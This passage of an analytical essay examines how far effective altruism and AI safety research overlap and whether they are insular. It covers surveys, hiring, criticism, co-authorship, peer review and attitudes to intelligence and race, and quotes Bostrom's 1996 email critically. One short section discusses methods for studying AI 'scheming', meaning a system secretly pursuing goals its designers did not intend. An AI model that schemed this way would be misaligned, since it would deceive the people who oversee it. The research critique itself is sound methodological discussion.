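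The two groups also had traits in common. Fewer than 15% of each scored high on appetite for risk. Both were unusually patient about money and overestimated how much their colleagues value intelligence.

### How effective altruists rank causes

The two data sets seem to contradict each other on whether effective altruists care most about AI. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarised about 1,850 people's answers to the 2024 EA Survey, which asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". AI risk and global health came out level, with around 70% of respondents putting each at or near the top. Biosecurity followed at 62%, and animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time. In 2015 global health was well ahead of every other cause, and AI has climbed steadily since.

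A person's engagement with the movement predicted these answers better than age, gender or ethnicity did. Rethink Priorities asked people to rate their engagement on a five-point scale, whose highest level describes someone who helps to lead an EA group or works at an EA organisation, and to divide the movement's resources between broad areas. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to helping people in the near term.

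This pattern fits Gleiberman's thesis, with AI at the core of the movement and poverty at its edge, but it doesn't show that anyone moved from one cause to the other. Someone convinced by the case for AI safety can become highly engaged by working on it full-time, while someone convinced by the case for malaria nets may only need to set up a monthly donation.

By contrast, the effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated global health, animal welfare and research on how to give as more promising than AI risk, but expected other effective altruists to put AI risk and existential risk first. They predicted that the community would give AI risk an average of 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their own average was 3.84. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists misjudge their own movement, and suggested that they were basing their view of it on its biggest funders.

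David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, disputed this. He pointed out that more than 500 employees of EA organisations had answered his survey, and that they put AI risk and biosecurity first. He also thought "promising" was ambiguous, since people may call a young cause promising because it has room to grow, without thinking that it should get the most money. AE Studio replied that its respondents could call every cause promising, whereas people asked about resources have to choose between causes, so the two surveys had measured different things.

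That is part of the explanation, but the main reason is probably who took part. AE Studio sent technical alignment researchers to a separate survey, which removed many of the effective altruists most likely to put AI first. The donations suggest that the remaining group also leaned towards animal welfare. Of the effective altruists' 164 charity choices, 81 were for animal welfare charities, including 31 for the Wild Animal Initiative. The list of charities on offer will have shaped those choices, but half is still a high share when only 21% of respondents to the EA Survey called animal welfare a top priority.

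AE Studio's respondents may therefore have understood their movement better than it appears. They had to predict the views of the EA community "as a whole", which includes the people AE Studio had sent elsewhere, and they said that AI would come near the top, as it did in the EA Survey. They may still have overestimated the strength of that support, and they seem to have underestimated how many others shared their interest in poverty and animals. Both surveys show that a large part of the movement thinks AI already gets too much of its attention, which critics often miss.

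### The overlap itself

None of these figures show how many people belong to both communities. AE Studio designed its surveys to keep the two groups separate, so they could not measure the overlap. When a reader asked how it had handled people who belonged to both, AE Studio said that some overlap was unavoidable and that its main results held however it filtered the data. In written comments that AE Studio summarised with a language model, alignment researchers described themselves as different from the typical effective altruist or rationalist, with more scientific training and more practical experience of AI. These comments don't show whether the researchers belonged to either group, since people can differ from the typical member of a group they belong to.

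In the 2024 EA Survey, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, but far fewer can have worked on it. Only 28.7%, or at most about 600 people, said that their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, and that figure covers every cause. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the whole field of AI safety, including policy and advocacy, had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Either many people in AI safety are not effective altruists, or many who are don't fill in the movement's surveys. Both are probably true, but these figures don't show how large each group is.

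In 2025 MATS surveyed 123 of its former AI safety fellows about their jobs, publications and funding. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used the profiles of more than 600 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, and found that around 80% still work in the field. Neither study reports whether these people consider themselves effective altruists, or whether the movement brought them to AI. No published survey of AI safety staff appears to include these questions. Asking them of a random sample of employees at the main organisations would replace most of the guesswork.

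The overlap may also be changing quickly. There was no EA Survey in 2025, when 80,000 Hours turned most of its attention to AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation in the Centre's programmes grew by 20–25% that year, after falling in 2023 and 2024. AI safety has been growing too, and the least is known about its newest recruits. Many of them started their careers after ChatGPT made AI a public concern, and they could have come to worry about it without ever meeting an effective altruist.

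## Insularity in effective altruism and in AI safety research

AI safety's newest recruits may never have met an effective altruist, but they could still be joining an insular field. Critics use "insular" for at least four things, and each can lead a group into error in its own way:

- The members resemble one another. People with the same training and outlook tend to share assumptions, so nobody notices when one of them is wrong.
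- Recruitment is closed. Jobs and grants go to people whom insiders already know, and the group misses able strangers.
- Members defer to insiders. If ten people hold a view because one respected member holds it, they look like ten witnesses but amount to one.
- Only insiders check the work. A mistake that everyone in the group is prone to make will get past every reviewer.

Similarity is the easiest of these to measure, which is probably why critics mention it so often, but on its own it proves little. The specialists in a narrow branch of number theory may all have studied under the same few professors, but a false proof still won't last long among them, because any of them can check it line by line and would enjoy finding the error. Predictions about future AI are much harder to check, so a shared blind spot can last longer in AI safety research.

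Variety in a group's guesses can make their average more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two people guess 6 and 14. Each is off by 4, but their average is exactly right. If both had guessed 14, each would still be off by 4, and so would their average. In general, the squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Disagreement therefore improves the group's answer as long as the members stay as accurate as before. Adding someone who knows nothing about the subject can make the average worse. The benefit comes from variance in the guesses, so people who differ widely in age, sex and nationality could still all make the same mistake.

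### Hiring people who agree

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had known effective altruism from the inside since 2015, set out her objections to its hiring habits on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in 2020. Her target was the preference for "value-aligned" people. She argued roughly as follows:

1. Effective altruists want the most good from each dollar and each hour, and people who already agree waste less time arguing. So EA organisations prefer to hire and fund people who are value-aligned.
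2. People who agree about so much probably share assumptions that none of them has examined.
3. Leaders choose whom to hire and fund, and they choose people who think as they do. Those who feel out of place leave or never apply, and the group becomes more uniform.
4. Members trust one another more than they trust outside experts, so they can dismiss a critic without looking into the criticism.
5. The movement therefore loses the means of noticing its mistakes, although it is working on questions where mistakes are very likely.

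Cremer searched the movement's public writing for a definition of "value-aligned" and didn't find one. Depending on the document, the term could mean supporting EA, working on the most important problems, or sharing a general worldview. The Centre for Effective Altruism had warned that less aligned newcomers might "dilute" the movement.

Cremer's strongest figures concern ethics. In the movement's 2019 survey, 81% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and 3% towards deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Among professional philosophers, the figures were 23% and 25%. She offered two explanations. Consequentialism might be correct and effective altruists better than philosophers at recognizing this, or something such as selection or groupthink might have made them converge. Selection could happen without gatekeeping,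 because a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract people who already think results are what matter. That would explain the similarity, but consequentialists might still all overlook the same objection.

The obvious reply is that an organisation needs shared aims. A malaria charity can't run well if half its staff think foreign aid does harm. A researcher at a central EA organisation later made the same point about AI, saying that someone who wants to stop AI progress and someone who wants to speed it up will struggle to achieve much together. Cremer accepted that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional, and she called for research on how much agreement is useful. She also said she was generalising from her own experience and did not know how far the process had gone.

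An employer can require staff to share its aim without requiring them to share its beliefs about the world. Two people can both want to prevent an AI catastrophe even if one puts its probability at 1% and the other at 50%. An organisation that hires only people with one of these views loses the disagreement that would have tested its plans, and Cremer's argument works well against that sort of hiring.

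### Criticism from inside the movement

Cremer soon saw how the movement treated a critic, when she and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the harm. They objected especially to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which takes possible catastrophes one at a time and estimates how likely each is to end humanity's hopes of a technologically advanced future.

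When the paper came out, Cremer posted an account of how colleagues had received it. The published text was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the two expected them to be sceptical. Many had engaged with it fairly and improved it. Others had accused the two of bad intentions. Some said the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop the paper from appearing, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars warned privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their EA funding. Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work.

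This is one side's account of unnamed people, and a reviewer can have honest reasons for opposing a paper's publication. Cremer also said she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. But even if funders would tolerate criticism, a young researcher who depends on them might be too afraid to voice it.

MacAskill replied publicly that it pained him to read this, and offered to fund in-depth criticism of EA, longtermism, or the practical conclusions people drew from them. Readers praised his generous reply, but accepting the money would have left the critics dependent on the people they were criticising.

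In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published "Doing EA Better", a critique of over 20,000 words. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers. "Doing EA Better" noted that the movement trains individuals to overcome their biases, but argued from research on collective intelligence that a group's judgement depends more on who belongs to it, how it distributes power, and what its norms are. In its view, groups judge best when they are diverse, fairly equal and open to many sources of information, while EA was uniform, hierarchical and closed, and so likely to have serious blind spots.

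Their leading example was FTX. They quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who observed that hardly anyone at the FTX Future Fund, whose grants went partly to preventing existential risks, had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. This is weak evidence of insularity, because professional investors with no ties to EA missed the fraud too. Stronger evidence is how the movement treated warnings from at least two people about Bankman-Fried. In 2022 it ran a contest to find and pay for good criticism of EA, and a pseudonymous entry about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as him won nothing. A comment that gave detailed reasons to be wary of him received so many downvotes that its writer eventually deleted it.

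"Doing EA Better" explains such failures by distinguishing shallow from deep criticism. Shallow criticism proposes a technical correction in the movement's own vocabulary, and effective altruists reward it. Deep criticism suggests that something fundamental is wrong or that a prominent person is mistaken, and people who offer it risk being seen as not value-aligned. The EA Forum's voting rules added to the effect, because some established users' votes counted for 10 or 16 times as much as a newcomer's and the site hid comments that scored too low.

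The ten also found that effective altruists defer to outside experts selectively, citing the authority of the computer scientist Stuart Russell when he says that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but ignoring or attacking earth-system scientists of similar standing, such as Johan Rockström, who say the same about climate change. The ten gave examples of neglected disciplines, including disaster research. Disaster researchers have long separated a hazard, such as an earthquake, from a vulnerability, such as badly built houses, and often find it more useful to reduce the vulnerability, whereas EA research on existential risk mostly works hazard by hazard. These examples are the most useful part of the critique, because readers can look up the neglected work and judge whether it would have changed anything.

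Defenders pointed to the contest and to the movement's habit of arguing about itself in public. The researcher who had defended shared aims called EA unusually open to criticism, mentioned his own published attack on GiveWell, and asked for examples of critics who had suffered serious consequences. The ten answered that examples were few because people who fear the consequences don't publish their criticism. That may be true, but it makes the charge hard to refute, because a lack of examples would then support it as much as many examples would. To test the charge, researchers could survey members anonymously about whether they have held back criticism, and why. They could also follow named critics over the years and compare their funding with that of similar researchers who kept quiet.

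### Ahmed's study of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, asked similar questions about AI safety. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, she worked with her colleagues there, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They published "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's way of producing knowledge, including what it accepts as evidence and whom it believes. The five tried to describe how people in AI safety create and pass on beliefs, without first deciding whether those beliefs are true.

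Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that her team began its research in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed people who held the ideas behind the fund. They had seemed close-knit but marginal, and she wanted to see what a large amount of money would do for them. Her team concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into a single community, which sustains itself through four kinds of activity.

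Career advice and online discussion are one source of insularity. A typical recruit has studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or, less often, philosophy. They read blogs and a short list of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. A student group or careers adviser may then suggest a job in AI safety, where the recruit's new colleagues will have read the same books. On online forums, people quickly build on one another's posts.

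Insularity also matters in forecasting. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and their numbers spread easily. In an interview with Ahmed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked everyone at a forum on AI for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance of disaster. If the forecasters have all read each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog called views on AGI "suspiciously correlated" and thought that many people had picked them up from friends and popular writing. The user added that this happens with other subjects too, and that new worldviews often need a circle of people to develop them.

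The third activity is writing research papers. Ahmed said on Overthink that much of the research appeared on web forums without peer review, because the community felt such urgency. The fourth is prize competitions, which bring in outsiders but let the sponsor set the question and choose the winners. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI, but it collapsed before it could pay.

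These activities can support one another. For instance, a forecast on a forum may persuade a student to change careers, and a prize may bring the student's first paper to a funder's attention. Ahmed's team showed convincingly that AI safety has its own institutions for all this, but not that the arrangement is unusual. Physicists also share textbooks, career paths and prizes. The team deliberately left other communities out of the study, so it had nothing to compare AI safety with. And because it started from a fund run by effective altruists, it was likely to find a field full of them. A study that began with safety papers at machine learning conferences might have described a different community.

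Some of Ahmed's observations are evidence against closed recruitment. She told Hendrix that the Future Fund had paid for computer science professors to take a break from teaching, and that some of them treated the money as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideas behind it. She had also met people in EA-branded clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. She worried that outsiders couldn't always see a project's connection to EA, and she and her colleagues had found forum posts advising people not to mention it. She wanted researchers to disclose their funding, as they would if a tobacco company had paid for the work.

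### Friends, funders and forums

AI safety funders and researchers often have close personal ties to each other and to people at the companies the researchers study. Transformer traced the links around METR, which tests advanced AI models. Several of METR's researchers came from companies that build such models, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His wife advises Coefficient Giving on AI. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have friends and partners at the companies whose work they may have to criticise.

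None of this proves that anyone has acted improperly, and the people Transformer interviewed generally thought their colleagues handled the conflicts in good faith. Academics in other fields also marry each other, but a university chemist whose spouse works at one funding agency can usually apply to several others. An AI safety researcher has fewer alternatives outside the companies, because federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research.

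Personal ties also affect hiring. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier, because he has to vet a stranger. In *Is EA's AI Safety Work Leaving Impact on the Table?*, a pseudonymous writer who had spent a year working on the overlap between AI safety and animal welfare complained of a "closed loop" in how organisations screen and fund people. One organisation's leader had offered the writer unpaid graphic design work. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, makes fun of the idea that newcomers multiply their impact by recruiting two more people like themselves, pointing out that if everybody did that, nobody would be left to do the research.

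AI safety research is open to newcomers, at least at the entry level. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. Many of the applicants must be strangers to the people who run it. But the mentors who choose among them already work in the field and may prefer applicants who share their interests.

Critics inside and outside the field think insularity leads researchers to follow intellectual fashions. Their usual example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text,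 complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. If they are right, insularity has wasted months of work that a literature search could have saved. Insiders can also change course, as Google DeepMind did when it cut back some of its interpretability research.

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. The discussions there are fast, detailed and often more careful than a journal's reviews. To join the Alignment Forum, even a professional alignment researcher must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that colleagues outside universities had given him for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences. They said they were too busy or didn't know how to write that sort of paper, and one told him,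 "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

### Do safety researchers work only with one another?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested whether AI safety is a closed circle by looking at how often its researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They counted a paper as purely about safety if it matched only their safety keywords, and applied the same rule to ethics. Then they mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had at least two of these papers.

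Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same side. Safety researchers wrote with other safety researchers 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers wrote with other ethics researchers 68.2% of the time. The overall figure is higher than either, probably because it leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects. If the purely safety and purely ethics authors had paired up at random, only about half of their collaborations would have been within one side, so chance doesn't explain the separation.

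The divide between AI safety and AI ethics research is less pronounced than Roytburg and Miller suggest. Of the authors in their network, 51% had done some work on each subject. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics. Another measure showed a proportionally larger gap. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

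Even so, the study provides little evidence about effective altruism. It left out preprints and forum posts, where the researchers closest to EA publish much of their work, and included many academics with no connection to the movement. It also found the ethics researchers nearly as inward-looking as the safety researchers. The gap between the two specialised fields may reflect different methods, and a comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields would show how unusual it is.

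Differences in method seem to matter. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical specialities put less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments, and collaborated less across disciplines. Most of the sample came from the contacts of a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers who avoid such meetings may be even more isolated.

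In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) think AI ethics and AI safety should begin with problems they already share. They analysed the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harms, and safety papers on risks from future capabilities, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. They downloaded the ethics papers from the proceedings of that field's two main conferences, but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so they gathered most of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

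### Who checks the results

Weak checking is especially risky when researchers expect a certain answer. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its designers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers were too ready to credit animals with human traits, relied on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee called Nim taught to sign, and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. After studying the videotapes, he decided that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers.

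The comparison is about method and doesn't settle whether AI systems scheme. A researcher could follow the advice by stating in advance what behaviour would count as scheming and what a harmless explanation would predict, then running enough trials to tell the two explanations apart. The critics work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the AI safety world, so at least some insiders are willing to challenge a popular line of research. Terrace was also an insider, and he changed his mind once he had a record he could check.

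Another insider, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny, and Navaie, who coded the papers alone, calls the work a pilot. The test is also hard to pass, since a new paper can cite a replication of itself only if someone arranged it before publication. Mainstream AI papers might do no better, but Navaie argues that safety research needs a higher standard, because a false assurance that a system is safe could do far more damage than an inflated benchmark score.

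Defenders of the field's publishing habits first point out that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. This delay is a good reason to post a test of a new model at once, since companies may have replaced the model by the time reviewers reply, but a weaker reason to leave a general argument about how AI systems form goals unreviewed, because people may rely on it for a decade. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of machine learning, argues that slow peer review has the benefit of giving a field time to work out what is important.

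The peer review that safety researchers skip is also often bad. Reviewers in machine learning are overworked and unpaid, and so many have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, one of the largest conferences, publicly condemned the practice. Most machine learning researchers now post their papers online before review. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes deep learning itself as a "monoculture" organised around benchmark scores and ever larger models. Safety researchers who sent all their work to mainstream reviewers would get a second opinion, but from a community with its own blind spots. Safety organisations could instead pay a few hostile experts to attack their most important claims, which would be faster than conference review and a harder test than posting on a friendly forum.

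The strongest defence of the field's insularity is historical. According to Krueger, most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The field's founders built their own institutions partly because universities didn't want them, and people who work for years on a neglected problem naturally get to know one another. But this defence is weakening. Saphra now calls the subject "super, super hot" among computer science students, so researchers who still talk only to old friends do so by choice.

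### What AI safety shares with EA, and what comes from company secrecy

Closed recruitment is the form of insularity that AI safety most clearly shares with effective altruism. The two draw on some of the same funders and social circles, and Cremer's account of leaders choosing people like themselves could apply to either. AI safety's rapid growth is making recruitment more open for junior staff, but probably less so for grantmakers. Members within each group are also fairly similar to one another, but the surveys of early 2024 found alignment researchers more male than effective altruists and less uniformly left-wing.

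The evidence for deference is thinner. Much of it consists of what members say about one another, and AI safety has no single set of leaders to defer to. MIRI, for example, wants everyone to stop building advanced AI, while Anthropic builds it. The community also responds to events outside it. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study posted on LessWrong, used a text classifier to track how the community discussed AI risk, and found a clear shift towards more tangible dangers after the release of ChatGPT. Most writers discussed the whole range of risks, and the shift didn't divide them into opposing groups.

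EA and AI safety researchers both publish on forums where insiders do most of the judging, though anyone can read the posts and object. AI companies can also stop outsiders from seeing safety work at all, a problem not familiar from EA. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who went through papers and blog posts before publication. Most of the staff's comments concerned how a result would look, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Even when a company does publish, outsiders often can't repeat the experiment because they have no access to the model.

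Cremer criticized secrecy within EA too, complaining that its leaders circulated confidential documents and asked others to trust the conclusions. But AI companies keep secrets because of competition and fear of bad publicity, and they would do so even if none of their staff had ties to effective altruism. Hiring a more varied staff would do little to reduce this secrecy. Reducing it would require giving outside reviewers access to the models and the right to publish their findings.

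Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure that let researchers protect trade secrets and dangerous information while still giving an independent party enough information to check a claim. A company that adopted such rules alone would expose its weaknesses while its rivals kept theirs hidden, so Navaie wants institutions to get companies to adopt them together.

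## The value placed on high intelligence

A group that listens mostly to its own members still has to decide which of them to believe. Critics say that effective altruists and AI safety researchers go by intelligence, and some connect this with racism. According to Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023), elite arrogance, naivety and billionaires' support produced a movement whose defences of inequality are often racist. This runs together three claims that need different evidence:

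- The movement selects for academic ability. Recruitment plans, admission criteria and figures on who gets in would show this.
- Members treat intelligence as the main measure of a person's usefulness or credibility. The best evidence would be cases where the cleverer person wins the job or the argument over someone stronger in other ways.
- Some members hold hereditarian views. They think genes explain much of the difference in intelligence between people or, far more contentiously, between racial groups. A few may also favour some form of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits. Evidence for this has to come from what members say they believe, and a critic who blames the whole movement also has to show how many believe it.

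A group can select for ability without ranking its members by it. Medical schools admit students with top grades, for example, but hospitals don't let the doctor with the best exam results overrule the rest. And someone who does rank people by IQ may think that schooling and nutrition explain all the differences in IQ.

### Recruiting the academically able

The evidence for selection is strong. Graduates of top universities are heavily over-represented in the EA Survey, partly by design. The Centre for Effective Altruism has concentrated its support for student groups on leading universities such as Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, reasoning that an hour of outreach achieves more there because their graduates are more likely to become influential. But elite universities favour the children of the rich, so this policy also selects for family background.

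Rationalists start working with talented people at a younger age. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that grew out of the LessWrong community, helped set up SPARC, a free summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers. A European camp, ESPR, followed. Open Philanthropy has funded both.

AI safety fellowships choose among older applicants. MATS's figures for summer 2026 imply that mentors wanted about 8% of applicants. But the mentors look for the ability to do research on a particular subject, which overlaps with general intelligence but is not the same.

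Whether such selection is a fault depends on the work. Finding the flaw in a proof takes unusual technical ability, so a mathematics department has good reason to test for it. But AI safety also involves law, politics and human behaviour. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, more than 55% of alignment researchers agreed that their field should be more multidisciplinary, though they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea. One respondent complained of computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature".

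### Intelligence and status

In a 2020 essay on value-alignment, Cremer argued that effective altruists also base a person's standing on intelligence. In her account, they believe that enough intelligence can solve almost any problem, so they give the most credit to whoever seems most intelligent. They introduce one another as smart. They think that technical AI safety and Open Philanthropy need the cleverest people, and jobs there carry great prestige. A few leaders, all men as far as she could tell, have a reputation for intimidating intelligence, though she thought nobody had recorded their IQs. Members defer to these leaders and regard this as humility.

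Her main worry was that prizing intelligence discourages criticism. When a leader's decision looks wrong to a junior member, either the leader has made a mistake or the junior member has misunderstood. Misunderstanding is embarrassing in a group that prizes intelligence, so the junior member says nothing and the leader never hears of the mistake. Outside experts are even less likely to be heard, because members can put any disagreement down to their own better reasoning.

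Cremer relied mainly on conversations for evidence. Her written examples included an essay in which Yudkowsky discussed his own intelligence, some half-joking tributes to him, and admiring questions people had asked MacAskill online. One reader shared her concern about hero worship but thought the questions to MacAskill were just "normal, nice things to say".

A document she described in Vox in 2023 is better evidence. In 2019 someone leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored people by "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. Staff were to score people who attended EA conferences on integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, value-alignment and IQ. Someone with an IQ of 100, the population average, would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those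 who worked on AI or for EA organisations scored highest.

The person behind PELTIV told Cremer that the Centre had dropped it, and one table in the draft was labelled "crappy" and "uncalibrated". On the EA Forum, one member pointed out that charities commonly keep databases that rate their supporters' potential. Another doubted that those databases include IQ, and wondered whether staff would have guessed it from a quick chat. The draft shows that somebody at the movement's central organisation thought IQ belonged in a formula for a person's value to the cause, but not that IQ counted for more than integrity or judgement, or that the Centre ever used it to make decisions.

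In AE Studio's surveys, ordinary effective altruists and alignment researchers said how much they thought various qualities matter, then predicted what their community as a whole would say. Both groups overestimated how much their peers value high intelligence, effective altruists by a factor of about 2.5. They also underestimated how much their peers value a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. AE Studio suggested that respondents consider intelligence necessary but not sufficient for having an impact, and wrongly think everyone else considers it nearly sufficient.

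The factor of 2.5 may make the gap sound larger than it is. For its questions about causes, AE Studio converted answers into points from −2 to +2. If it did the same here, the factor could come from an average prediction of 1.5 points and an average answer of 0.6, which are 4.5 and 3.6 on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5. The comparison also relies on people to report their own values accurately, and few people like to admit that they judge colleagues by cleverness. Their predictions may be closer to the truth if they are based on who gets hired and whose opinions people repeat.

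So the surveys don't refute the claim that members put intelligence first, but they support Cremer's argument about silence, which depends only on what people think their colleagues value. A junior researcher who expects colleagues to prize cleverness will hesitate to ask a question that might sound stupid, even if every colleague would have welcomed it. Researchers could find out what organisations really reward by comparing applicants' test scores, work samples and references with who received offers.

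Giving intelligence some weight is reasonable. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated how well different hiring methods predict job performance. They estimated a correlation of 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions. Ignoring ability would mean losing useful information, but an employer who treated it as the main measure of a person would do worse than one who interviewed carefully.

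### Bostrom's email

Evidence that effective altruists value intelligence does not show what they think about race. The best-known evidence about their views on race is an email that Nick Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a student in London, to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. Discussing offensive ways of communicating, he gave the example sentence that black people are more stupid than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. In the passage that The Daily Beast reproduced, he wrote that he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than "mankind in general". He denied disliking black people, then used a racial slur to state the hatred that most readers would take the sentence to express.

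In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the archive, and published the email himself. His *Apology for an Old Email* repudiated it completely and called the slur repulsive. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He left the debate over whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to people with more relevant knowledge. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice in genetic screening and selection, including some uses that would count as enhancement. He said the email did not represent his views "then or now", but never directly addressed its claim about average IQ.

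In *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, posted on the EA Forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "reprehensible" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally (Hashim, 2023). Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objected that the statement confidently made a wrong claim and misrepresented the community it spoke for, in a comment that reached 177 points. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2023), a research group in Bostrom's own field, went further than the Centre. It called the idea that racial differences in intelligence have a genetic basis "very harmful and scientifically dubious", and said that people should generally discuss it only to push back against it.

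Individual members disagreed too. A Nigerian member living in Britain thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold more acceptable views. Another found the apology badly lacking in empathy, and blamed Bostrom for setting off a debate about race science by bringing up genetics, which the email had not mentioned. Oxford University investigated. According to the extract Bostrom published, it told him in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist". It also accepted that his apology was sincere.

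The email is good evidence of what one founder of the field believed in his early twenties, but not of what other members believe. He was claiming a gap in average scores, and someone can believe in that gap while thinking that poverty and bad schools cause it. Other members' reactions are slightly better evidence of their own views, but the votes for Habryka's comment are hard to interpret, since readers may have objected to the wording of the Centre's statement rather than its stand on racism.

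### Manifest and "human biodiversity"

A similar argument broke out in June 2024 over Manifest, a forecasting conference. Manifold, a prediction-market company, held it in Berkeley at Lighthaven, a venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong. The Guardian reported that attendees included a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers it linked to racism and misogyny. One speaker, the political writer Richard Hanania, had written for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym when he was younger and has since disowned those articles.

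Defenders said that the organisers had not chosen speakers for their views on race, and that listening to someone doesn't mean endorsing them. Hanania had an obvious connection with the subject because his think tank had run a forecasting tournament on Manifold. Critics replied that the guest list affects who else attends. People who expect to hear strangers debate whether their race is less intelligent will probably stay away, and the conference loses their contributions. Both sides may be right. Manifest wasn't an EA event, though, and it shows what some people in the wider network will tolerate rather than what they believe.

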